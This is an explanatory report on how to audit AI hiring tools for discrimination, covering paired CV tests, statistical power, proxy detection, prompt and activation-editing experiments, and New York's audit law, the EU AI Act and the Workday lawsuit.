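| What the model had seen | Called it a fairness test from a list of options | Called it a fairness test in its own words |
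|---|---|---|
| One CV under four names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| One CV under four names of the same race and sex, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Four different CVs, with names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Four different CVs, with names of the same race and sex | 74% | 5% |

The list of options clearly prompted some of the answers, because the models chose "fairness" for about three-quarters of the requests in the last row, which contained no racial comparison. The descriptions they wrote in their own words are probably a better guide. In these, the models nearly always identified an undisguised comparison as a fairness test but seldom identified a disguised one. They never described a request with a single application as a fairness test, so recognition is less of a concern for tests like the one by Gao and colleagues.

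The models gave equal ranks to every set of CVs that differed only in a name or a hobby. They may have done so because they recognised the test, but equal ranks are also the correct answer for such CVs, and the prompt allowed ties. Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 among applicants for aid. When only the names differed, most models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. In disguised comparisons the gap was $121. Lukk suggests that the models either recognised the test or had learned to answer that kind of question carefully, and acknowledges that equal treatment may be the right answer. Under all three explanations, an undisguised comparison can understate how unequally a model treats ordinary applicants.

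### Disguised comparisons

The auditor disguises a comparison by using CVs of different quality and rotating the names among them. In the simple layout below, CV 1 is the strongest and CV 4 the weakest.

| Request | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, CV 1 | Black, CV 2 | Hispanic, CV 3 | Asian, CV 4 |
| B | Black, CV 3 | White, CV 4 | Asian, CV 1 | Hispanic, CV 2 |
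| C | Hispanic, CV 4 | Asian, CV 3 | White, CV 2 | Black, CV 1 |
| D | Asian, CV 2 | Hispanic, CV 1 | Black, CV 4 | White, CV 3 |

Because the applicants in each request differ in quality, a single request doesn't look like a test and can't show bias on its own. Across all four requests, however, each group is given each CV once and each position once. If one group's average rank is still lower after many such sets, its names are the likely reason.

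The rotation has to be exact. In a side experiment on whether rewording the instructions changed the ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule accidentally gave Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for the ones given White names. One rewording then seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications. An auditor can catch this error by checking the average quality of each group's applications before looking at the results.

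### How small a gap the test can detect

A test that finds no gap may have been too small to detect one. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance).

Suppose a vendor tests 200 pairs on a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs. The detection limit is

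2.8 × √(0.058 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

The vendor would probably miss the model's actual gap of 2.12 points, since it would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. "We found no bias" is therefore incomplete unless the vendor also reports the smallest gap its test could reliably detect.

Auditors can check their method by planting a disparity of known size in the data. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, they measured a planted effect of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They estimated planted effects of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either estimate from zero. The method can therefore find large disparities but may miss very small ones.

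Auditors use equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out a gap of a stated size. The auditor chooses the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin, and calculates a 90% confidence interval. The auditor concludes that any gap is smaller than the margin only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for rankings at 0.067 positions, the gap that Lukk had found for Asian names. Their original hiring test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.251 positions or more, so its null result was almost no evidence against a gap of 0.067. After they added 600 sets of applications, the 90% interval for Black names ran from about −0.04 to +0.05, inside the margin. They decided to add these sets after seeing the first result, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from a test planned from the start. In lending and triage,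 the detection limits for rankings remained at 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the tests there could have missed a gap of 0.067.

For ratings, the margin was 0.090 points. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names, with a 90% interval that reached 0.084. The data therefore rule out an advantage as large as the one Lukk found, but not one slightly smaller. The difference was significant before the correction for multiple tests but not after it. It also matches the direction of most results from Gao and colleagues and from AgentFairBench. A small preference for Black-coded names when models judge applications one at a time is therefore more plausible than exactly equal treatment.

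In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, and the smallest gap the test could detect was about 0.5 points. A gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's would have been obvious. But the researchers used only twelve hiring profiles and a short prompt with no company details, so the result does not show that these models would be free of discrimination with an employer's own prompt.

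### Testing a live hiring platform

An outsider can test a live platform by sending it pairs of invented applications and comparing the replies. Two applications were enough to expose iTutorGroup's alleged age limit, but detecting a gap of a few percentage points takes far more. An outsider would need roughly 1,100 applications under each set of names to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in Boston and Chicago, where the callback rates were 9.7% and 6.5%. Kline and colleagues sent each company about 770 applications on average, which was enough to measure the average gap across companies precisely but gave a much rougher estimate for any one company.

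Few employers advertise enough similar jobs to receive 2,200 test applications without noticing. Platforms may require a verified telephone number or reject duplicate CVs, and their terms of use often forbid invented profiles. Games and video interviews need a real person, and two people will never give identical performances. An outside auditor also sees only an invitation or a rejection, so a gap could come from the software, the recruiter or both. The method also raises an ethical problem, because invented applicants take up recruiters' time and may push real ones below the cut-off.

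An outsider could sign up as an employer, upload test CVs and see the scores directly, if the vendor accepts them as a customer and its contract allows testing. Getting access to the underlying language model is easier, but testing it alone leaves out the vendor's prompt and the rest of the product.

Auditors can make fewer requests by choosing better texts to submit. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trains a small model on the system's answers so far and uses it to choose the next texts. On short biographies of men and women, it produced stable estimates with fewer requests than ordinary sampling. However, that test measured whether a system recognised people's occupations equally accurately for both sexes, not the effect of changing the identity on a single CV. The method also needs scores, which live platforms rarely show to applicants.

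### Criteria that disadvantage a group without using identity

A paired test detects only the effects of the signal that the auditor changes. The insurer described earlier uses a filter that rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year. If an auditor changes the name on every CV from a man's to a woman's, the filter's decisions stay the same. The paired test therefore shows no difference, although the filter lets through 92% of the male applicants and only 76% of the female ones.

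The same is true of learned criteria. The pymetrics models never received applicants' names, so changing the names could not have revealed any of the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* states that tests with edited CVs measure how a model responds to the edits, not whether it has a disparate impact on real applicants. Morla and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark cannot replace an audit of impact ratios on an employer's real data.

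An auditor can get closer by changing the criterion instead of the name. Suppose that adding a one-year employment gap to otherwise identical CVs lowers the chance of an interview by 30 percentage points. Among the insurer's applicants, 24% of the women and 8% of the men have such a gap. If the penalty is the same for everyone, it lowers women's selection rate relative to men's by

0.30 × (0.24 − 0.08) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

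The paired test supplies the first number. The other two have to come from the insurer's records of who applied.

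## Auditing the data, the instructions and the model itself

Outcome audits and paired tests can show that a system treats groups differently, but an employer must know the cause to fix the problem. To find it, an auditor needs access to the training data, the rules and prompts, and ideally the model. The auditor can then change one part at a time and see whether the disparity shrinks.

Vendors differ greatly in how much they let auditors see. *We're using AI more and more for hiring* (Engler) compares two audits. HireVue's auditors read the documentation for one assessment and did not analyse its data or models. The Northeastern team that audited pymetrics received data, documentation and source code. Engler recommends unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models. Vendors would also have to keep old versions, because an auditor can't explain past rejections by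 examining a model that has since changed. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains that the EU's AI Act lets designated equality bodies obtain a vendor's documentation and request further tests.

### Checking the labels

People who use a scoring system often don't know exactly what it predicts. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a health organisation whose staff call their software a "risk engine". The software's promotional materials show that it predicts how much a patient's care will cost over the next year. The staff use it to choose patients who need extra help, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so predicted cost understates Black patients' needs. The real systems behind the example predicted costs accurately for both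 groups, so accuracy checks did not reveal this problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend writing down what the system should predict and comparing it with the label it was trained to predict. The insurer might want to predict how well someone handles claims, while the label records whether a manager hired them. If the two differ, high accuracy doesn't show that the system predicts what it should. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) trained one model on past screening decisions and another on hiring managers' decisions. Their AUC scores were 0.83 and 0.68. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen accepted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one. Each model's score was the same for men and women, which means it reproduced past decisions about both equally well, whether or not those decisions were fair.

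The auditor next counts how many people from each group are in the data, how many have a favourable label and how many have no label. In the earlier example of prejudiced managers, this count would show that they hired 32% of the men and 20% of the women. It would also reveal groups that are too small for the model to learn from.

An auditor needs an independent measure of performance to tell whether the labels are wrong, because counts alone can't show this. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Managers rated each person's current performance and future potential as low, medium or high. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top rating for performance but 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. They were also 13% less likely to be promoted, and the potential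 ratings explained up to half of that gap.

Women received higher performance ratings at the next evaluation than men with the same potential ratings, and were less likely to leave the company. If the potential ratings had been accurate forecasts, the two groups should have performed about equally well. Performance ratings are also managers' opinions, but Benson and colleagues had sales figures for some employees, and women did better on those too. A hiring model trained to predict "high potential" from these records would learn to underrate women.

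### Testing for proxies

An auditor measures how much the permitted features reveal about a protected characteristic by training a second model to predict that characteristic from them. The auditor tests this model on people who were not in its training data. An AUC of 0.5 on this test means the model does no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the groups perfectly.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, ran this test on CVs sent to eight American IT firms by applicants who had reported their sex. Men and women often have different jobs, which would make sex easy to predict, so the researchers matched each man's CV with a woman's that showed similar experience, education and skills. This left 348,000 CVs, from which they then deleted more and more of the text.

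| Deleted from the CVs | Model predicting sex | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simple word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Simple word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words and hobbies | Simple word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | Neural network that reads words in context | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | The same network | 0.72 |
| Also the next 10,000 | The same network | 0.64 |
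| Also the next 20,000 | The same network | 0.54 |

The neural network extracted much more information about sex from the same text than the word counts did. An auditor should therefore use a model at least as capable as the hiring system, or the test may miss proxies that the system can use. Some of the revealing words look harmless, such as "aggressively" on men's CVs and "collaboratively" on women's. The last three figures are probably too low, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the network after deleting those words, and a retrained network might have used other clues.

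Newer text models also detect these clues. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine embedding models on synthetic CVs with equal numbers of men and women. Classifiers using the embeddings and a few other CV features identified the applicant's sex correctly 97% to 99.5% of the time. With names, pronouns and titles removed, they were still right 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

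A proxy test shows only that a hiring system could sort applicants by sex. To check whether it does, the auditor can compare men with similar qualifications whose CVs the second model rates as more or less like women's. If the men whose CVs are more like women's get lower hiring scores, the system is probably penalising some of the proxies.

Deleting proxies eventually removes information the employer needs. Parasurama and Sedoc could lower the AUC for predicting applicants' sex to about 0.7 before their screening model became worse at predicting callbacks. But callbacks are recruiters' past decisions, so if recruiters favoured men, some of the accuracy lost beyond that point may only have been the model's ability to copy that preference.

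### Removing instructions

An audit of the instructions starts with a list of every fixed rule, filter, cut-off and prompt, including the vendor's standing prompt and the dates each version was in use. The auditor then scores the same applicants with and without one of these items. Because the applicants stay the same, differences in their qualifications cannot explain a change in the results. If the item is a filter, the people it rejected may never have received a score, so the auditor has to run them through the rest of the system.

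Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to an employer that uses a language model. A neutral prompt contains only the job description. In its own prompt, the employer adds one sentence to ask for an unbroken work record and another to ask for continuous recent experience.

| Prompt | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48% | 50% | 0.96 |
| Employer's full prompt | 36% | 48% | 0.75 |
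| Without the sentence on work records | 38% | 48% | 0.79 |
| Without the sentence on recent experience | 39% | 49% | 0.80 |

The gap is 2 percentage points with the neutral prompt and 12 with the employer's, so the added sentences account for 10 of the 12 points. But deleting either sentence alone narrows the gap by only 2 points. Both sentences disadvantage people returning from a career break, so either one is enough to reject most of the same women. An auditor who removed only one sentence at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered much. The auditor can avoid this mistake by adding each sentence separately to the neutral prompt, or by removing both.

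The employer's prompt also selects fewer people, 420 instead of 490, which can by itself lower the impact ratio. If the system produces scores, the auditor can check this by raising the cut-off under the neutral prompt until it also selects 420. If the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread across groups, the ratio would still be about 0.95. Selecting fewer people therefore explains very little of the drop to 0.75, and the rest comes from how the added sentences change the ranking.

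A removal test can also show that a suspicious-looking instruction isn't causing the discrimination, as Karvonen and Marks found with the diversity language in Meta's careers text. The employer should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks went further and changed what happened inside the model. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Models often represent a concept such as race as a direction in these numbers, so moving along it makes the signal for one group stronger and the signal for the other weaker. The researchers removed the signal in four steps:

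1. They gave the model synthetic texts about people of different races and calculated each group's average activations at every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get the direction that separates them. They also divided each number by its usual spread, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the direction to a length of 1.
3. They measured the position of each group's average along this direction and took the midpoint.
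4. While the model read a real CV, they moved its activations along the direction to the midpoint and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

They repeated the process for sex. In symbols, if *v* is the activation, *u* the direction and *b* the midpoint, the edited activation is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction. Say that the White average is at 3 and the Black average is at −1, so the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.6 moves down by 1.6, one at −0.4 moves up by 1.4, and both end at 1. The model can then no longer use this direction to distinguish the two applicants.

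The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to below 1 point. Mistral Small and Gemma 3 12B, which had the largest race gaps under the Meta prompt, had gaps of more than 10 points before the edit. The models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7. Under the Meta prompt, the edit also raised the share of people Gemma 3 12B accepted from 54% to 67% and lowered Mistral's from 40% to 33%, so an employer would have to check its cut-off again after such an edit.

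The experiment is good evidence of cause because the researchers changed the models' internal signals of race and sex while keeping the CVs and prompts the same. The gaps nearly disappeared, so they must have depended largely on those signals. The same models had small gaps when the prompt left out the details about Meta, so the company details and the models' response to identity seem to have produced the larger gaps together. The experiment cannot show which stage of training created that response. The signals may also carry information that tends to accompany race or sex, such as social class.

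Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study in which Nguyen and Tan also edited how models represent race, but with less success. The edits reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly with different prompts.

To make these edits, an auditor needs access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Karvonen and Marks edited four models whose weights anyone can download. They could test Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini only by sending prompts, so only those models' developers could run the same experiment on them. A vendor that builds its product on an open-weight model could give its auditor access to the weights.

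A model's internal activity may also reveal differences that its decisions don't. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found a direction for expertise in models' activations by comparing sentences about being an expert with sentences about being a beginner. Moving the activations of a small Gemma 2 model towards expertise raised the share of IT applicants it accepted from 50% to 75%, and moving them the other way lowered it to 25%. Positions along this direction differed between demographic groups even though the models' hiring rates for those groups did not differ significantly.

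Such differences could be an early warning of bias that would appear under another prompt, but the evidence for this is weak. In Llama 3, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the scores are a poor guide to its decisions. Karvonen and Marks also looked for internal signs that would predict which models became biased under realistic prompts. They found a suggestive pattern in a few models, but could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

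### Whether the score predicts performance

To judge whether a disparity is justified, the employer needs to know its cause, but it also needs evidence that higher scores go with better work and that the same score means the same thing for each group.

Suppose the insurer records how many claims each new employee settles correctly in a day. An auditor fits an equation that predicts this number from the hiring score and the employee's sex, and gets

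claims per day = 4 + 0.2 × score + 1.5 (if the employee is a woman).

The score is useful, since 10 more points go with two more claims settled a day, but it underrates women. A man who scored 70 settles 18 claims a day on average, while a woman with the same score settles 19.5. A woman who scored 62.5 also averages 18, so a cut-off of 70 for everyone rejects some women who would do better than men it accepts. The auditor should also check whether the score predicts performance more strongly for one sex. If it does, the equation needs a different slope for each sex.

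The insurer has these figures only for people it hired, but it could learn more by hiring a few applicants from just below the cut-off. It also needs a measure of job performance that doesn't depend on supervisors' opinions.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

Even a score that predicts performance may cause more disparity than necessary. Under American law, a job-related practice can still be unlawful if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves the same purpose equally well with less disparity. An auditor can look for such an alternative by building several versions of the system and comparing their usefulness and disparities.

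Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys set a limit on how much accuracy they would give up, then chose the version with the smallest difference between men's and women's scores. For CVs without explicit signs of sex, the average error could be up to 10% higher than that of the version tuned for accuracy alone. If three versions had errors of 0.050, 0.053 and 0.058, and gaps in selection rates of 12, 5 and 3 points, the limit would be 0.055 and this method would choose the second. pymetrics instead chose the most accurate model that passed the four-fifths rule. That approach gives a vendor no reason to reduce a disparity further once the model passes.

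The researchers deliberately trained their models on scores biased by sex, because employers rarely have unbiased scores. The error therefore measures how closely a model matches biased scores, and the researchers point out that a slightly higher error can be preferable. They allowed an error of 30% for the original CVs, which contained names and pronouns.

They also tested a training method that makes a model discard information about sex. One part of the network is trained to predict the applicant's sex from a shared part that is also used for scoring. Training adjusts the shared part to make sex harder to predict while keeping it useful for scoring. The method helped mainly with the original CVs and could not replace removing names and pronouns from the text.

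Benson and colleagues compared alternatives by their effect on future performance, which is a better standard than agreement with past decisions. They estimated that ignoring potential ratings would nearly close the promotion gap between men and women, but that the people promoted would perform worse, because the ratings contained useful information despite their bias. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve predicted performance.

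That second option shows that the existing system was not the best available, but an employer could hardly adopt it unchanged. Adjusting ratings by sex invites a disparate treatment claim, and managers might respond by giving women lower initial ratings. Better evidence of potential, such as a trial period in a more senior role, might achieve some of the same benefit without considering employees' sex.

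### Separating qualifications from proxies

A disparity can include some differences that an employer could defend and others that it could not. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) divides the gap between men's and women's scores into three parts. The first arises through qualifications, defined as education and years of experience. The second arises through proxies, defined as the applicant's name and home state. The remainder is called the direct effect.

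Paired tests can't make this division because they keep qualifications the same for everyone. Yu and colleagues therefore generated 60,884 CVs for five occupations, using American population data to reproduce the real relationships between sex, race, age, education, experience and location. They then estimated, for example, how men would score if they kept their own names and home states but had women's qualifications. Qualifications and proxies can affect each other, so the result depends on which the researchers change first, and they averaged the results of both orders.

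The table gives three of their results in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Positive figures favour men, and an asterisk marks an effect whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model and occupation | Direct | Qualifications | Proxies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.88* | +1.63* | −0.78* | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school teachers | +0.09 | +0.83* | +0.05 | +0.98* |
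| Mistral 7B, nurses | +3.42* | −0.44* | −4.63* | −1.65* |

An outcome audit of GPT-4o-mini's average scores would find almost no difference between male and female software developers. Men gained 1.63 points through their qualifications, but the other two effects cancelled this out. Significant direct and indirect effects cancelled out, leaving no significant total effect, in only 6 of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and characteristic.

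The direct effect needs careful interpretation. These CVs did not state the applicant's sex, so a model could infer it only from other details, chiefly the first name. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models did infer applicants' sex and used it. But the analysis sorted first names only into typically male, typically female and neutral, so the direct effect could include the effects of differences between names within a category. The two effects are also hard to separate because few men have typically female names. It is safer to add them together, which gives about −1.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and −1.2 for Mistral, whose large opposite effects mostly cancel.

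Photographs gave the models a much clearer signal. Yu and colleagues also tested models that accept images on the CVs with and without a synthetic photograph of the applicant. In an extreme case, InternVL2-8B favoured men for construction labourer jobs by 0.07 points without the photograph and by 7.16 with it. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of the 20 comparisons. An employer can avoid this risk by removing photographs before scoring.

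Llama's result for teachers would be the easiest to defend, because differences in qualifications account for nearly all of the gap. The employer would still have to show that the job requires those qualifications. Favoring years of experience, for instance, disadvantages people who took time off to raise children, and the extra years may add little to someone's teaching. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other employers or countries might classify the same details differently. The method's accuracy also remains uncertain, because they have not yet tested it on a model with a known, planted bias.

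## Who must audit, and what laws and lawsuits have brought to light

Employers and vendors hold most of the evidence an auditor needs, and they rarely have to share it. Some laws make them publish results or write down how they tested a system. Others give rejected applicants or their lawyers a right to see records, but neither kind of law makes all the evidence available.

### New York City's audit law

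New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. An employer may use a covered tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

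DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires the auditor of a tool that selects applicants to calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, a full audit has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 impact ratios. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate.

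If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity at the cut-off the employer really uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The results are then

above the median: 550 men and 450 women, an impact ratio of 0.82

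in the top 200: 122 men and 78 women, an impact ratio of 0.64.

The employer would publish the first ratio even if it interviewed only the top 200.

The law leaves out age and disability, so a tool could reject most applicants over 50 and still get a clean audit. *Auditing the Audits* cites research that attributes the narrow list of characteristics partly to industry lobbying. The omission matters more now that employers use language models. Bone and colleagues found that post-training increased the penalty for older applicants, and Wang and colleagues found a penalty for disabled applicants.

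The audit also does not have to examine each job separately. DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lets an auditor combine data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different positions. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The pymetrics results showed how pooled ratios can hide disparities in individual positions.

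Local Law 144 makes the employer alone responsible for ensuring that an audit takes place, even though the vendor usually has the model and most of the data. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a poor result, although general discrimination law still applies.

### How employers decide that the law does not cover them

The law covers only tools in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or decides how much weight each one gets. It would not cover a fixed age limit like the one alleged at iTutorGroup, because a person wrote that rule. It also would not cover software that searches a CV database for people to contact, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

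The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP recognises three ways in which this can happen:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on a recruiter's rating and 30% on a written test, the law covers the tool because its score has the largest weight. If the score and the recruiter's rating count for 50% each, the law doesn't cover the tool, even though its score now counts for 50% rather than 40%. Few employers write down such weights, so whether the law applies depends largely on how they describe what their recruiters do. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who were free to ignore a system's recommendations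 mostly followed them, which suggests that such descriptions can be misleading.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City.

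These numbers are low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation the researchers call null compliance. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools, but not for jobs in New York.

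The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* converts to a maximum of $547,500 a year. That figure assumes one violation a day, but the law does not say whether each job or applicant counts as a separate violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its report before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below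 0.8 for two groups. The researchers could not establish why the employer removed it.

### What the published audits contain

Of the 386 impact ratios that *Null Compliance* collected, only nine were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* later examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two figures are closer than they look. If 9 in 386 ratios were low and they were spread at random, the chance that a full audit of 23 ratios had at least one would be

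1 − (1 − 9/386)²³ ≈ 0.42, or 42%.

The second sample is also larger and more recent. But both studies used audits that employers and vendors had chosen to publish, so the unpublished audits may well be worse.

All of the low ratios in the second study involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other sets followed no clear pattern.

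Missing demographic data makes many of the passing ratios uncertain. The researchers calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question. Suppose an audit lists 200 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 100, and another 50 applicants of unknown race. The most selected group has a rate of 55%, so the reported ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.91. The limits are

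if all 50 were Hispanic and rejected: (100 ÷ 250) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

if all 50 were Hispanic and selected: (150 ÷ 250) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.09.

In the real audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under an assumption about the unknown applicants that the researchers acknowledge is extreme. The figure fell to 28% when they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

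Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few past applications, and 16% of the audit reports used it. DCWP sets no requirements for how to create this data. Two audits could not have detected bias in the tool being audited, because one used randomly generated scores and the other used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Even audits that used real applications could fail to show how the employer that posted them treated its own applicants. Reports for HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained many identical figures, apparently because they drew on the same analyses. The law allows this, but readers cannot tell how much of the data came from each company.

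It is also hard to tell whether a tool has improved. The researchers had 25 audit reports for 2023 but found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of them. Some employers erased the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Most audits did not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

### How New York enforces its law

DCWP relies mainly on complaints. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, people can report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. The city's Commission on Human Rights handles complaints about discrimination itself. An applicant who received no notice may not know there is anything to report.

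In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's complaint line about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells the audits the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

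DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results. One company may account for several of these. The more serious gap is that the review included only companies that had published audits, so it left out any employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

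DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, promising better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* had described DCWP as having no legal power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law does give it this power and that DCWP rarely uses it.

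Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, reports that under Sam Levine, who became commissioner about ten months earlier, DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The note lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among DCWP's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

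### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of the work on the vendor. It classes software as high-risk if it filters applications, evaluates candidates, or is used to decide on promotions and dismissals. It exempts systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Scoring someone's likely performance at work is profiling under EU law, so few CV-scoring systems should qualify for the exemption. A vendor could not easily escape the AI Act by giving a score less weight, as an employer in New York can with the audit law.

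Article 10 requires the vendor to use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to examine it for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This happens, for example, when a vendor retrains a model on people the model selected. The vendor must then take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The Act does not set a maximum disparity or prescribe a test such as the four-fifths rule.

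The Act also addresses the shortage of demographic data. As passed in 2024, it lets vendors of high-risk systems process sensitive information such as race or health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The vendor must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the information, keep it from other organisations and delete it once the bias is corrected. The permission does not require applicants to disclose this information. Sex and age are not classed as sensitive, so vendors could already collect them more easily.

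Vendors must write technical documentation that describes the data, the design and the tests, and keep it for ten years. Employers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using the system. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. But the public does not get selection rates, and for hiring systems the vendor, not an independent auditor, checks whether it has met the requirements. Regulators and the equality bodies that Mittelstadt describes can demand the documentation. A vendor that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

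Under the Act's original text, the duties for hiring systems start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Vendors and applicants therefore need to check the dates in the current version of Article 113 before they rely on any of these duties.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies that its software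 discriminates.

Those rejections are weak evidence on their own, because long runs of them are common in competitive hiring and these all allegedly went through one vendor. Mobley also says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that the decision was automatic, but it doesn't show why he was rejected.

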